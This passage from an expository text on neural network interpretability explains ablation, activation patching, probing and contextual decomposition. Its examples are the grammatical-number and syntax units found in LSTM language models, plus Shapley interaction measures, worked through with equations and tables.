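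Ablation can also cause errors that don't come from losing the unit's information. If a unit's activity is rarely zero at that point in a sentence, setting it to zero puts the network into a state it doesn't normally reach, and that state may itself cause errors. One way to address this is resampled ablation, which replaces the unit's activity with its activity on another, randomly chosen input. The unit then has a value it takes in normal use, but one that carries no information about the current sentence's subject.

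Patching may put a network in an unnatural state even when each value in that state is natural on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with two units whose natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of the state (1, 0) into the state (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also measured departures from natural states in three common intervention methods, including one based on sparse autoencoders.

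Some departures from natural states are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by $W$, and the patch adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h+v) = Wh$ and nothing downstream changes. Other departures activate pathways that are inactive on natural inputs, and these pathways can even produce the answer the experimenter expected. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the intervention with a penalty that keeps patched states near natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the departures without lowering the intervention's accuracy.

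Lakretz and colleagues ablated units by setting their activity to zero. The errors are still evidence against general disruption, because each ablation harmed performance on one grammatical number and largely spared the other, and the network still handled simple sentences after either ablation. Zero is also plausibly close to the singular unit's normal activity when the subject is plural, since each number has its own unit in this network.

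### How the gates protect the number

An ablation alone cannot distinguish a unit that stores number from one that, for example, keeps other units' gates open. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To find the role of the two number units, Lakretz and colleagues worked out what a unit would have to do to store number, then recorded the two units' gates.

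The cell update $c_t = f_t c_{t-1} + i_t g_t$ suggests how an LSTM could carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb. At the subject, the forget gate should be near 0, to clear old content, and the input gate near 1, to write the new number. From then until the verb, the forget gate should be near 1 and the input gate near 0. The output gate should open just before the verb, when the network has to predict it.

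Suppose "boy" sets the singular unit's cell to −0.9. If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0 when the network reads "cars", the cell stays at −0.9 whatever the candidate value is. If both gates were 0.5 and the candidate were 0.9, the new value would be 0.5 × (−0.9) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0, and the cell would no longer store the fact that the subject is singular.

Both units behaved in this way, except that the input gate stayed partly open on the word directly after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number. The delay in closing does little harm, because an interfering noun rarely comes right after the subject.

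The units' output weights are also consistent with the units storing the subject's number. The singular unit encodes a singular subject as a negative value. Its weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so the product is positive and raises the probability of those forms. The weights of both number units form separate groups for singular and plural verbs, unlike those of two arbitrarily chosen units.

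### Redundancy

Since no single ablation seriously harmed performance on the simple sentences, the network must also store number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on the cell states of all units except 776 and 988 at the subject, then tested it on later words, using only sentences whose two nouns differed in number. The probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random sentence with a plural subject above a random one with a singular subject, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal. The score stayed fairly high through the word before the second noun, then fell to about 0 at that noun. In "the boys near the car", for example, the remaining units switched from encoding the number of "boys" to encoding the number of "car".

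Ten of the LSTM's units, which Lakretz and colleagues call short-range units, clearly encode the number of the most recent noun. Ablating all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten units. The LSTM thus has a redundant short-range code for easy sentences and a sparse long-range code for difficult ones. When the network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units usually still encoded the right number, so interference from the short-range code may cause some of its errors.

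Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, found more redundancy in Italian. They tested an Italian LSTM of the same size and trained 19 more from different random starting weights. Removing a single unit did not reduce accuracy to chance in any of the 20 networks. In the original network, removing the most important unit, number 815, lowered accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and from 98 to 95 per cent for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. The unit handles both singular and plural, with positive values for plural and negative values for singular.

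The remedy is to ablate units together, but 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs. Lakretz and colleagues therefore ranked the units by the damage each did when removed alone, then removed them cumulatively from the top. With plural subjects, average accuracy reached chance after two units were removed and fell to about 10 per cent after more. Accuracy that low means that the networks defaulted to the singular once the plural signal was gone, rather than guessing at random. However, the ranking can miss two units that back each other up completely, because removing either one alone does no apparent damage and both end up near the bottom of the list.

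The storage pattern held in 19 of the 20 networks, where the top-ranked unit's gates behaved as in the English model. Seven of these units encoded both singular and plural. A similarly small set of units carried grammatical gender.

A small LSTM trained on an artificial language showed the same contrast between sparse and redundant storage. In this language, nouns come first and their verbs follow in reverse order, so the last noun agrees with the first verb. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) found that with two or three nested pairs, ablating unit 23 reduced accuracy on the outer verbs to near or below chance when their nouns were singular. No single ablation did this for the innermost verb. Unit 23 carried the grammatical number of three nouns at once, at different scales, which resembles the onion representations in small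 GRUs. Recording the unit's activity word by word revealed how it keeps the three apart, which ablation could not show because it removes all three together.

Later components can also partly compensate for an ablated one. Hu and colleagues cite work that found this in transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, where the amount of compensation varied between inputs. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated component is unimportant.

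### Units that track syntax

A number unit can keep the subject's number until the right verb only if its input gate stays closed and its forget gate stays open between the two words. Something must therefore control when the gates open and close. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units do this by tracking the structure of the sentence, and used a probe to look for them.

Lakretz and colleagues measured syntactic depth as the number of phrases still open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are", where the subject phrase ends. Depth normally rises with position in the sentence, so a probe could predict it well from word position alone. To prevent this, they selected 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences so that every combination of position and depth within a set range was equally common.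 A linear regression on the hidden state then accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in depth. They treated the units with exceptionally large weights in this regression as candidate syntax units.

The usual objection to probing is that a probe can detect information the network never uses. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the probe may pick up a correlate of the property, such as word frequency when the property is part of speech, or later layers may not use the property. The survey does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability.

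In a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, the same kind of probe learns an arbitrary labelling, such as a random class for every word in the vocabulary. If the probe does almost as well on this as on the real property, its accuracy mostly reflects its own capacity to memorise. A control task cannot show that the network uses the property, because that requires intervening on the network.

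Experiments on transformers show that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether the model uses the activations the probe reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied an image model that counts objects. In its middle layers, probes could barely read the count from the image patches that contained objects, yet changing those patches' activations changed the answer. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the same patches, but changing their activations had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested the removal of sparse autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output reversed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

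Part of the trouble lies in how researchers fit probes. Suppose one unit holds grammatical number with some noise, while a second holds it exactly but at a hundredth of the scale. An unpenalised least-squares probe puts a huge weight on the second unit. It decodes number perfectly, but if the network relies on the first unit, moving the state along the probe's direction barely affects the output. Penalising large weights shifts the probe towards the first unit. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports this kind of failure for least-squares probes in a toy transformer, even when they were trained on every possible input. Choosing the penalty by testing interventions gave probes that were largely faithful to what the model used and that pointed in directions along which the activations vary a lot.

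Lakretz and colleagues tested their syntax units by ablating them together and comparing the damage with that from ablating 1,000 random sets of the same size. Ablating the syntax units did significantly more damage on four tests with intervening nouns, and the difference on a fifth fell just short of significance ($p = 0.052$). The network therefore depends on this group of units, but the result does not show that it depends on them for their information about depth.

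### Using a probe to change the LSTM

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already used probes to intervene on the same English LSTM. They trained a probe, which they call a diagnostic classifier, for each of ten components to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural. The components were the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates in each of the two layers.

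The second layer's cell state gave the best results. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the words of a sentence, was 91 per cent when the LSTM went on to prefer the correct verb and 65 per cent when it did not. Giulianelli and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each word position and tested it on the others. Classifiers trained between the subject and the verb worked well on one another's positions, but those trained at the subject or the verb did not work well elsewhere. The LSTM apparently changes how it encodes the subject's number soon after reading the subject, which fits the later discovery of separate short-range and long-range units.

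In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. That suggested where to intervene. After the subject, Giulianelli and colleagues paused the LSTM, computed the classifier's error $E$ against the correct label, and shifted both the hidden and cell states to reduce it:

$$h \leftarrow h - 0.5\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial h}$$

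For a linear probe, this moves the state along the probe's direction $w$. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence as usual.

Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on natural sentences, and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on nonsense versions of them with the same grammar. The natural test set had only 41 sentences, so the gain there was just three sentences, from 32 to 35, compared with 18 of the 369 nonsense sentences. In "an official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", and after the change it gave "suggests" a clearly higher one. The probabilities of the words between "estimate" and the verb barely moved, so the change was fairly specific to number.

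The method requires the right answer in advance, so it is a causal test but not a practical way to improve the model. It shows that the classifier's direction overlaps with one the LSTM uses. The two need not be identical, since a shift along $w$ can also include components that don't affect the network's output.

### From syntax unit to number unit

Among the syntax units, number 1150 had an unusually clear pattern. Its cell activity was high from the subject to the main verb, then dropped abruptly. This held even when a relative clause put another verb in between, so the drop was not simply triggered by the next verb.

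Lakretz and colleagues then examined the weights from unit 1150 to the gates of the two number units. They scaled each weight by the sending unit's maximum activity and measured how many standard deviations it was from the average weight entering the same gate.

| Weight from unit 1150 to | Plural unit (776) | Singular unit (988) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

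While unit 1150 is positive, these weights push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. When the unit turns negative at the end of the dependency, the weights push the gates the other way and allow an update. The two number units also inhibit each other, which helps give the output layer an unambiguous signal.

This is a small circuit in which a syntax unit supplies the timing and the number units supply the content. Ablations and recordings support the number units, but the evidence for the connection between unit 1150 and the gates is weaker. Lakretz and colleagues inferred it from the weights and did not change the unit's activity to test whether the gates changed too. Unit 1150 also has only partial control of the gates, because they receive input from hundreds of other units. None of the other syntax units had a clear connection to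 the number units.

### A prediction about nested clauses

If the long-range mechanism can hold only one subject's number at a time, it should fail when a sentence requires two. In "the boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters", the network has to keep the number of "boys" until "know", and the number of "farmer" past "fathers" until "watches". The long-range units are already storing the number of "boys" when "farmer" appears, so Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the network would make agreement errors on the inner verb, "watches", but not on the outer verb, "know", even though "know" is farther from its subject.

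They tested this in the Italian LSTM with 4,096 sentences for each of four constructions. The network made almost no errors when one clause followed the other, because the long-range units no longer had to store the first subject's number when they stored the second's. In the nested sentences, it did better than chance on the outer verb. When the two subjects differed in number, it did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually giving it the number of the outer subject. Without the phrase "near the fathers", the short-range units could help, and accuracy on the inner verb was above chance.

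The prediction is impressive because it specifies which verb fails and in which direction, but the failure is limited evidence for the mechanism because networks without LSTM gates can make the same error. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, found that four versions of the transformer GPT-2 also fell below chance on the inner verb when its singular subject stood between two plural nouns. The stronger evidence in the LSTM is the recorded activity of unit 815, which held the outer subject's number throughout the inner clause.

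The 2020 study also tested 61 Italian speakers. They too made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, but stayed just above chance ($p = 0.028$). The comparison may depend on practice. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cites a finding by Andrew Lampinen that people perform near chance the first few times they see difficult nested structures, even after training.

### Whether separate patches add up to a circuit

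Patching can test what a component contributes more directly than ablation, because researchers can predict the specific new output a patch should produce. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied patching to LSTMs and GRUs that had learned to count. The networks read between 1 and 20 symbols, then a trigger, and had to produce one response for each symbol.

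Grant and colleagues hypothesised that the hidden state contains a single count, which goes up with each symbol and down with each response. If so, copying the count from a run that has read five symbols into one that has read three should yield five responses. They learned a rotation of the hidden state that put the count in a few coordinates, rather than looking for a single counting unit. They trained the rotation on the outcomes of such patches and tested it on new ones. The recurrent networks did encode a single count, although the fit ranged from very close to poor depending on the architecture and the details of the task.

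A circuit requires more than this, since it combines several measured effects. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patches to one site at a time can miss exactly the interactions that determine whether the effects combine. Suppose component A feeds component B, so that normally $b = a$, and both are 0 on the clean input. Two candidate mechanisms for the output are

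$$Y_1 = a + b \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_2 = a + b + 5a(b - a)$$

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The mechanisms agree on every single-site patch because these patches reach only states where A has its clean value or B follows A as usual, and the extra term is zero in both cases. Kadu and colleagues use the idea of reachable states in this sense. The states that an experiment visits determine which explanations it can separate, even before anyone looks at the outputs.

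Kadu and colleagues' theorem gives the share of a polynomial's coefficients that single-site patches leave undetermined. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. Single-site patches give its values only along two lines that cross at the clean state, which fixes 7 combinations of the coefficients and leaves the other 3, or 30 per cent, undetermined. With five sites there are 56 coefficients and the patches fix 16 combinations, leaving 71 per cent undetermined. These figures apply when the connections are linear. In an idealised connection through a sigmoid gate, no polynomial term is completely undetectable, so the problem may be less severe in an LSTM, but Kadu and colleagues tested no recurrent network of that kind.

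Their remedy is to run the last two interventions in the table and compute

$$T = Y(\text{both}) - Y(\text{A patched, B held}) - Y(\text{B patched}) + Y(\text{none})$$

This is the measure of interaction between two inputs, applied to two components. It gives 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0 for $Y_1$ and 8 + 4 − 2 + 0 = 10 for $Y_2$. A value of zero means B's effect is the same whether or not A has changed.

In GPT-2 small, Kadu and colleagues applied the test to a published circuit that completes sentences in which one of two people already named gives something to the other. If the two are Mary and John, and John is the giver, the circuit supplies "Mary" as the next word. When they held or replaced the output of the circuit's later component, changing the earlier one typically altered the later one's effect by only 2.6 per cent, although the largest deviation in a typical run was 17 per cent. A replication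 on 24 new prompts met both size limits they had registered in advance. They still treat the result as exploratory because the comparison with components outside the circuit was inconclusive. Separately measured effects can therefore combine almost additively, but researchers have to check whether they do.

No one has run such a check on the LSTM's agreement circuit. One version would copy unit 1150's negative activity from just after a verb into the middle of "the boy near the cars". If Lakretz and colleagues are right, this should lower the singular unit's forget gate and make the stored number fade. If unit 1150 acts mainly through the singular unit, repeating the patch while holding the singular unit at its clean values should restore most of the lost accuracy.

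## How an LSTM combines the words it reads

Ablations and patches can find the units that carry a property such as grammatical number, but they reveal less about how an LSTM combines particular words. For example, "favorite" is strongly positive but "used to be my favorite" is negative, and an explanation of the LSTM's prediction should account for both. Removing words one at a time cannot do this reliably, because interactions between words distort each word's score. Contextual decomposition, a method from Murdoch and colleagues, splits the LSTM's state into a part due to a chosen phrase and a remainder.

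### Splitting the state

At every step, the method writes the hidden state and the cell state as sums:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t \qquad\qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

The $\beta$ parts come only from the phrase, and the $\gamma$ parts hold everything else, including whatever depends on the phrase and other words together. All four parts start at zero. The method updates them while the LSTM runs as usual, so the method needs no extra training.

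To divide the output of a tanh or $\sigma$ among its inputs, Murdoch and colleagues add the inputs one at a time, note how much each changes the output, and average over all orderings. For a tanh with two inputs, the share of the first is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

For $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = -1$, the shares are 1.24 and −0.48, which add up to tanh(1) = 0.76. A gate has at most four inputs (the current word, the two parts of the previous hidden state, and the bias), so there are at most 24 orderings. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always added the bias first.

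Each gate is now a sum of a phrase share, a share from the rest and a bias share, for example $i_t = i^P + i^R + i^b$. The candidate $g_t$ splits in the same way. Multiplying out the cell update $c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$ gives 3 × 2 products from the first term and 3 × 3 from the second, 15 in all. Five of them go to the phrase:

$$\beta^c_t = (f^P + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^P \odot g^P + i^P \odot g^b + i^b \odot g^P$$

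These are the products that involve only the phrase and possibly a bias. The other ten go to $\gamma^c_t$. To get the hidden state, the method splits the tanh of the cell and multiplies each part by the whole output gate, because splitting the gate too did not improve the results. After the last word, the classifier computes its class scores as weighted sums of $h_T$. Applying the same weights to $\beta_T$ gives the phrase's score.

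Suppose one entry of the cell is still zero when the LSTM reads "good" in "not good". "Good" contributes 0.8 to the candidate and nothing to the input gate. The gate's bias is zero, so the gate would be 0.5 without "not". "Not" lowers it to 0.1 through the hidden state, a contribution of −0.4. The entry becomes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

| Chosen phrase | Phrase part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | −0.32 |
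| "not" | 0 | 0.08 |
| "not good" | (0.5 − 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 |

"Good" keeps its positive score of 0.40 even though "not" cancels most of its effect. The interaction between the two words is their joint score minus their individual scores, or 0.08 − 0.40 − 0 = −0.32.

### Sentiment and negation

Murdoch and colleagues tested the method on LSTMs trained to classify film reviews and Yelp reviews. They first compared its scores for single words with the fixed score that a logistic regression gives each word. They then looked for film reviews containing a phrase, between one and two thirds of the text, that people had labelled with the opposite sentiment to the whole review. A good method should score the positive phrases higher than the negative ones. The last column of the table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for this separation, which is 1 when the two groups' scores don't overlap.

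| Method | Word correlation, film reviews | Word correlation, Yelp | Separation of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Leave one out | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

The two gradient methods use derivatives of the output with respect to the words. Leave-one-out replaces a word's vector with zeros, and cell decomposition, an earlier method, gives each word a coefficient. Integrated gradients did well on single words but scored 87 per cent of the positive phrases as negative, apparently because its word scores reflect the sentiment of the whole review. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition was the only one of the five methods to score "favorite" as positive.

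The word correlations are weak evidence because an LSTM that uses context should differ from a model that ignores it. The phrase test is better, but it compares scores with people's judgement of the phrase, so a method could do well by producing plausible scores that do not match the LSTM's computation.

To study negation, Murdoch and colleagues searched the film reviews for phrases of fewer than ten words that begin with a negation, such as "isn't very interesting" or "isn't a bad film". As in the "not good" example, they calculated the interaction by subtracting the scores of the negation word and of the words it negates from the score of the whole phrase. The interactions were clearly positive when the negation made the phrase positive and clearly negative when it made the phrase negative. They were also at the extremes of the range found in short phrases generally. The leave-one-out method,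 the only other one of the five that can compute such interactions, gave two distributions that overlapped around zero. The LSTM therefore seems to have learned negation as a strong interaction between words, although Murdoch and colleagues report the result only as a histogram.

### Interdependence and syntax

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, turned contextual decomposition into a measure of how far two words or spans depend on each other. Let $h_A$, $h_B$ and $h_{AB}$ be the phrase parts of the hidden state when the chosen words are $A$, $B$, and both together. The decompositional interdependence is

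$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\|h_{AB} - (h_A + h_B)\|}{\|h_{AB}\|}$$

If $h_A = (1, 0)$, $h_B = (0, 1)$ and $h_{AB} = (1.5, 1)$, the difference between $h_{AB}$ and $h_A + h_B$ is (0.5, 0), which has length 0.5. Dividing this by the length of $h_{AB}$, 1.80, gives an interdependence of about 0.28. If $h_{AB}$ were (1, 1), the interdependence would be zero. It should be higher for "piece" and "cake" in the idiom "piece of cake" than for "slice" and "cake" in "slice of cake", which is literal.

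The measure ignores the sign of the interaction, and it gives suppression a higher score than amplification of the same size. If $h_{AB}$ were (0.5, 1), the difference would again have length 0.5, but the interdependence would be 0.45.

Saphra and Lopez trained a one-layer LSTM with 400 units to predict the next word of Wikipedia text, then computed the interdependence of word pairs in a collection of parsed English sentences. They measured syntactic distance as the number of links between two words in the parse. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", "trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the". Words close in the parse also tend to be close in the sentence, and nearby words interact more regardless of syntax. Saphra and Lopez therefore compared only pairs the same number of words apart, and analyzed open word classes such as nouns separately from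 closed ones such as determiners, which are more predictable.

Within these groups, interdependence broadly fell as syntactic distance rose, most clearly for words far apart in the sentence. An earlier version of the study, *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion by applying the measure to the output scores instead of the hidden state. The LSTM has no built-in parser, so it must have learned from text to combine syntactically related words more closely. These results are averages over many word pairs and do not identify the units or gates responsible.

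### Long rules built on short spans

An LSTM might combine words this way because it builds long-range rules on short sequences it has already learned. Alternatively, it might learn long-range rules directly. For example, "either" predicts a later "or" whatever words come between them, so a network could in principle learn this rule while ignoring those words.

To separate the two possibilities, Saphra and Lopez generated texts of a million random symbols from a vocabulary of 1,000. Each text contained 1,000 instances of an artificial rule in which an opening symbol was followed by a span of fixed length and then a closing symbol. In one text, the spans occurred only inside the rule. In the other, the rule used 100 familiar spans, each of which occurred 10 times inside the rule and 1,000 times elsewhere. They trained a one-layer LSTM with 200 units on each text.

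The network trained on familiar spans learned to predict the closing symbol sooner than the other network, but only when the test used the same spans. When tested on new random spans, it never learned to do so. Saphra and Lopez used contextual decomposition to isolate the opening symbol's part of the state. That part alone predicted the closing symbol at the right position even after new spans, and it began to do so earlier in training than in the other network. This showed that the network had not merely memorised whole sequences.

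The familiar-span network had thus learned the rule but made it depend on the spans. Its predicted probability of the closing symbol rose substantially as the chosen phrase included more of a span. In the other network, the opening symbol alone produced a high probability. The interdependence between the opening symbol and the span was also much higher in the familiar-span network, and it grew during training. The closing symbol followed only 10 of each familiar span's 1,010 occurrences, so frequency cannot explain this reliance on the span.

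Another possible explanation for the faster learning is that familiar spans are easy to predict and so cause only small errors, which leaves training freer to correct errors on the rule. Saphra and Lopez confirmed that the corrections from familiar spans were smaller. The case for bottom-up learning therefore rests mainly on the interdependence results, which support it for one level of structure, a memorised string inside a rule. Natural phrases are predictable for reasons other than rote repetition, and Saphra and Lopez caution that an LSTM may treat them differently.

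Later work looked for learned sequences in the hidden state. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) trained a simple recurrent network on character sequences containing a known pattern and found activity patterns that recurred whenever the known pattern did. While training the network on a new sequence, it also replaced the network's state with the typical state from a learned sequence, which forces the network to continue as it would in the learned sequence. Interventions like this could test more directly whether a network builds new sequences from those it has already learned.

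### Who gets the credit

Saphra and Lopez found that the two parts of the state add up to the whole with a relative error below $10^{-5}$, measured at the logits (the output scores before conversion to probabilities). But this accuracy doesn't show whether the division is right, because different divisions can have the same sum. In the "not good" example, every row of the table adds up to 0.08, but so do many other pairs of numbers.

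The phrase part also depends on the other words, so changing a word outside the phrase can change the phrase's score, as Saphra and Lopez acknowledge. With $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = -1$, the first input's share of the tanh was 1.24. If the second input were 0, that share would be 0.96.

In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) proposed instead crediting the phrase when a gate driven by other words lets the phrase's content through. In subject–verb agreement, for example, the subject supplies the grammatical number, but the words in between determine when the LSTM needs it, and they act through the gates. The original method would remove the stored number from the subject's score at every step where other words hold the forget gate open. The new allocation still gives the phrase no credit when the phrase only gates content from elsewhere, and it credits products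 of two biases to the phrase only while the LSTM is reading that phrase.

In the example, "not" gates content from "good". Under the new allocation, "good" scores (0.5 − 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.08, "not" scores 0 and "not good" scores 0.08, so the interaction is zero. On this one entry, decompositional interdependence would fall from 0.32/0.08 = 4 to zero, even though the network and its output are the same. Saphra and Lopez mention other allocations but keep the original, so their measure includes gating effects that Jumelet and colleagues would assign to one of the words.

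Jumelet and colleagues applied their version to the English language model in which Lakretz and colleagues had found the number units. They computed the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs from one part of the state at a time. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct verb form scored higher.

| Sentence | Whole state | Subject's part | Biases' part | Subject's part without bias interactions |
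|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, singular subject | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| Simple, plural subject | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| Singular subject, then plural noun | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| Plural subject, then singular noun | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |

The biases alone favour the singular almost everywhere, but a plural subject provides enough evidence for a plural verb. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that singular is the model's default and that plural requires evidence. This fits the results for the Italian LSTMs, which also defaulted to the singular after ablation. Frequency alone does not explain the default, since the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text as the singular forms.

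The model showed a similar default for pronouns. In sentences that referred to two people with unambiguously female nouns, it gave "he" a higher probability than "she" in 1.2 per cent of cases. When the nouns named stereotypically female occupations, it did so in 84.6 per cent. Here the default was also the more frequent form, as "he" occurred nearly four times as often as "she".

The numbers depend even on the order in which the method adds inputs. Murdoch and colleagues put the bias first, which gives it a larger share, while Jumelet and colleagues averaged over all orderings. Putting the bias first would change the last column of the table from 69.7 to 7.7 per cent for simple sentences with a singular subject. The conclusion about the singular default holds either way, but the percentages depend heavily on the method. They are also not the results of an intervention, because the method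 computes them from parts of a state, which no run of the LSTM produces on their own.

### Convolutional networks and hierarchies

Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended contextual decomposition to convolutional networks. A convolution is linear apart from its bias, so it can process the two parts separately. The method divides the bias in proportion to the sizes of the two results. At a max-pooling layer it finds the position with the largest total and keeps both parts from there. At a ReLU it uses

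$$\beta \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta) \qquad\qquad \gamma \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta + \gamma) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\beta)$$

with the old values on the right. A first version with different rules for biases and ReLUs performed poorly on deep image classifiers, so Singh and colleagues changed them.

These rules can give a different interaction score from the baseline definition. In the AND unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ with both inputs at 1, an input chosen alone receives half of the bias, so $a$ and $b$ each score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Together they score 1, so the interaction is zero, whereas it was 1 from a baseline of zero. A low interaction score from this method therefore does not rule out an AND. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, where $b$ inhibits $a$, both definitions give −1.

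Singh and colleagues used the scores to build a hierarchy for each prediction. The algorithm starts with single words or small image patches, tries adding a neighbour to each group, and keeps the enlarged groups whose scores rise most. In one misclassified film review, the LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase beginning "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise" as negative, and made its error only when it combined the two. In a photograph that an image classifier labelled "puck", the hierarchy showed that the hockey player's skates also supported that label. HEDGE, a 2020 method described in the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), instead starts with the whole text and splits it into smaller parts.

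Eleven graduate students used such explanations to guess which of two networks was more accurate. For the classifier of natural photographs, only the hierarchies, out of four kinds of explanation, led to better guesses than chance, but their lead over the others was not statistically significant ($p$ between 0.07 and 0.15). The students also ranked the hierarchies highest for trust in that classifier's predictions, though this ranking does not measure whether the explanations are correct.

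### Shapley interactions

The averaging over orderings inside a gate comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley used it to divide a joint payoff among players. Shapley interaction indices apply the same idea to the network as a whole. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present. For two other words $i$ and $j$, an index takes a weighted average of

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

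over all sets $S$ of the remaining words. This is the interaction formula for two inputs, averaged over many baselines. It needs no access to the gates and works on any architecture, but a text of 20 words has over a million subsets, so researchers usually have to sample.

The choice of index affects how word pairs rank. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compared several indices on a film review containing the words "blown away". That pair had the strongest interaction under three Shapley-based indices, with scores of 0.293, 0.345 and 0.318, but the second strongest pair was different each time: "remember" and "blown", "the" and "first", or "was" and "remember".

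The replacement for an absent word can matter even more. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small LSTMs with 20 units on artificial languages until they made no errors. In one language, a string was valid if its round and square brackets were properly nested, so a network had to relate each bracket to its partner. They scored each measure by how highly it ranked the interaction between partners, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. The Shapley–Taylor index, a common variant, scored 0.583 with zeros in place of the absent brackets and 0.999 with brackets of the other type.

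That replacement has no obvious equivalent in English. Zeros gave some of the best agreement with syntax for a transformer that judged whether English sentences were acceptable, so the small test did not predict which choice would work on the larger model. Jumelet and Zuidema left out contextual decomposition because, they write, its extensions allow only adjacent groups to interact. But Saphra and Lopez applied their extension to words that were not adjacent, so it could be tested on known rules.

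The evidence about syntax in transformers is mixed. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, reported that interactions follow syntax more closely in BERT, which fills in missing words from the context on both sides, than in GPT-2, which predicts the next word. The published version, *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion. In GPT-2, every significant correlation between syntactic distance and interaction was negative once the words' positions were held fixed, as in the LSTM, whereas some in BERT were positive. The GPT-2 correlations lay between −0.05 and −0.09, so syntactic distance accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in ranked interaction. Because the effect is so small and the main comparison reversed between versions, the study is weak support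 for a general link between interaction and syntax.

The published results on idioms are more convincing. Words interacted more strongly in fixed expressions than in ordinary text, and more strongly in true idioms such as "close call" than in common phrases such as "near miss", whose words keep their usual meanings. The words in both kinds of phrase often occur together, so frequent co-occurrence alone does not explain the difference.

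### Contributions by component

One can also divide a network's output among its components instead of its input words. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) divides it among hidden units, both in artificial networks and in models of the retina. It found that small, recurring groups of contributions account for much of the output in artificial networks.

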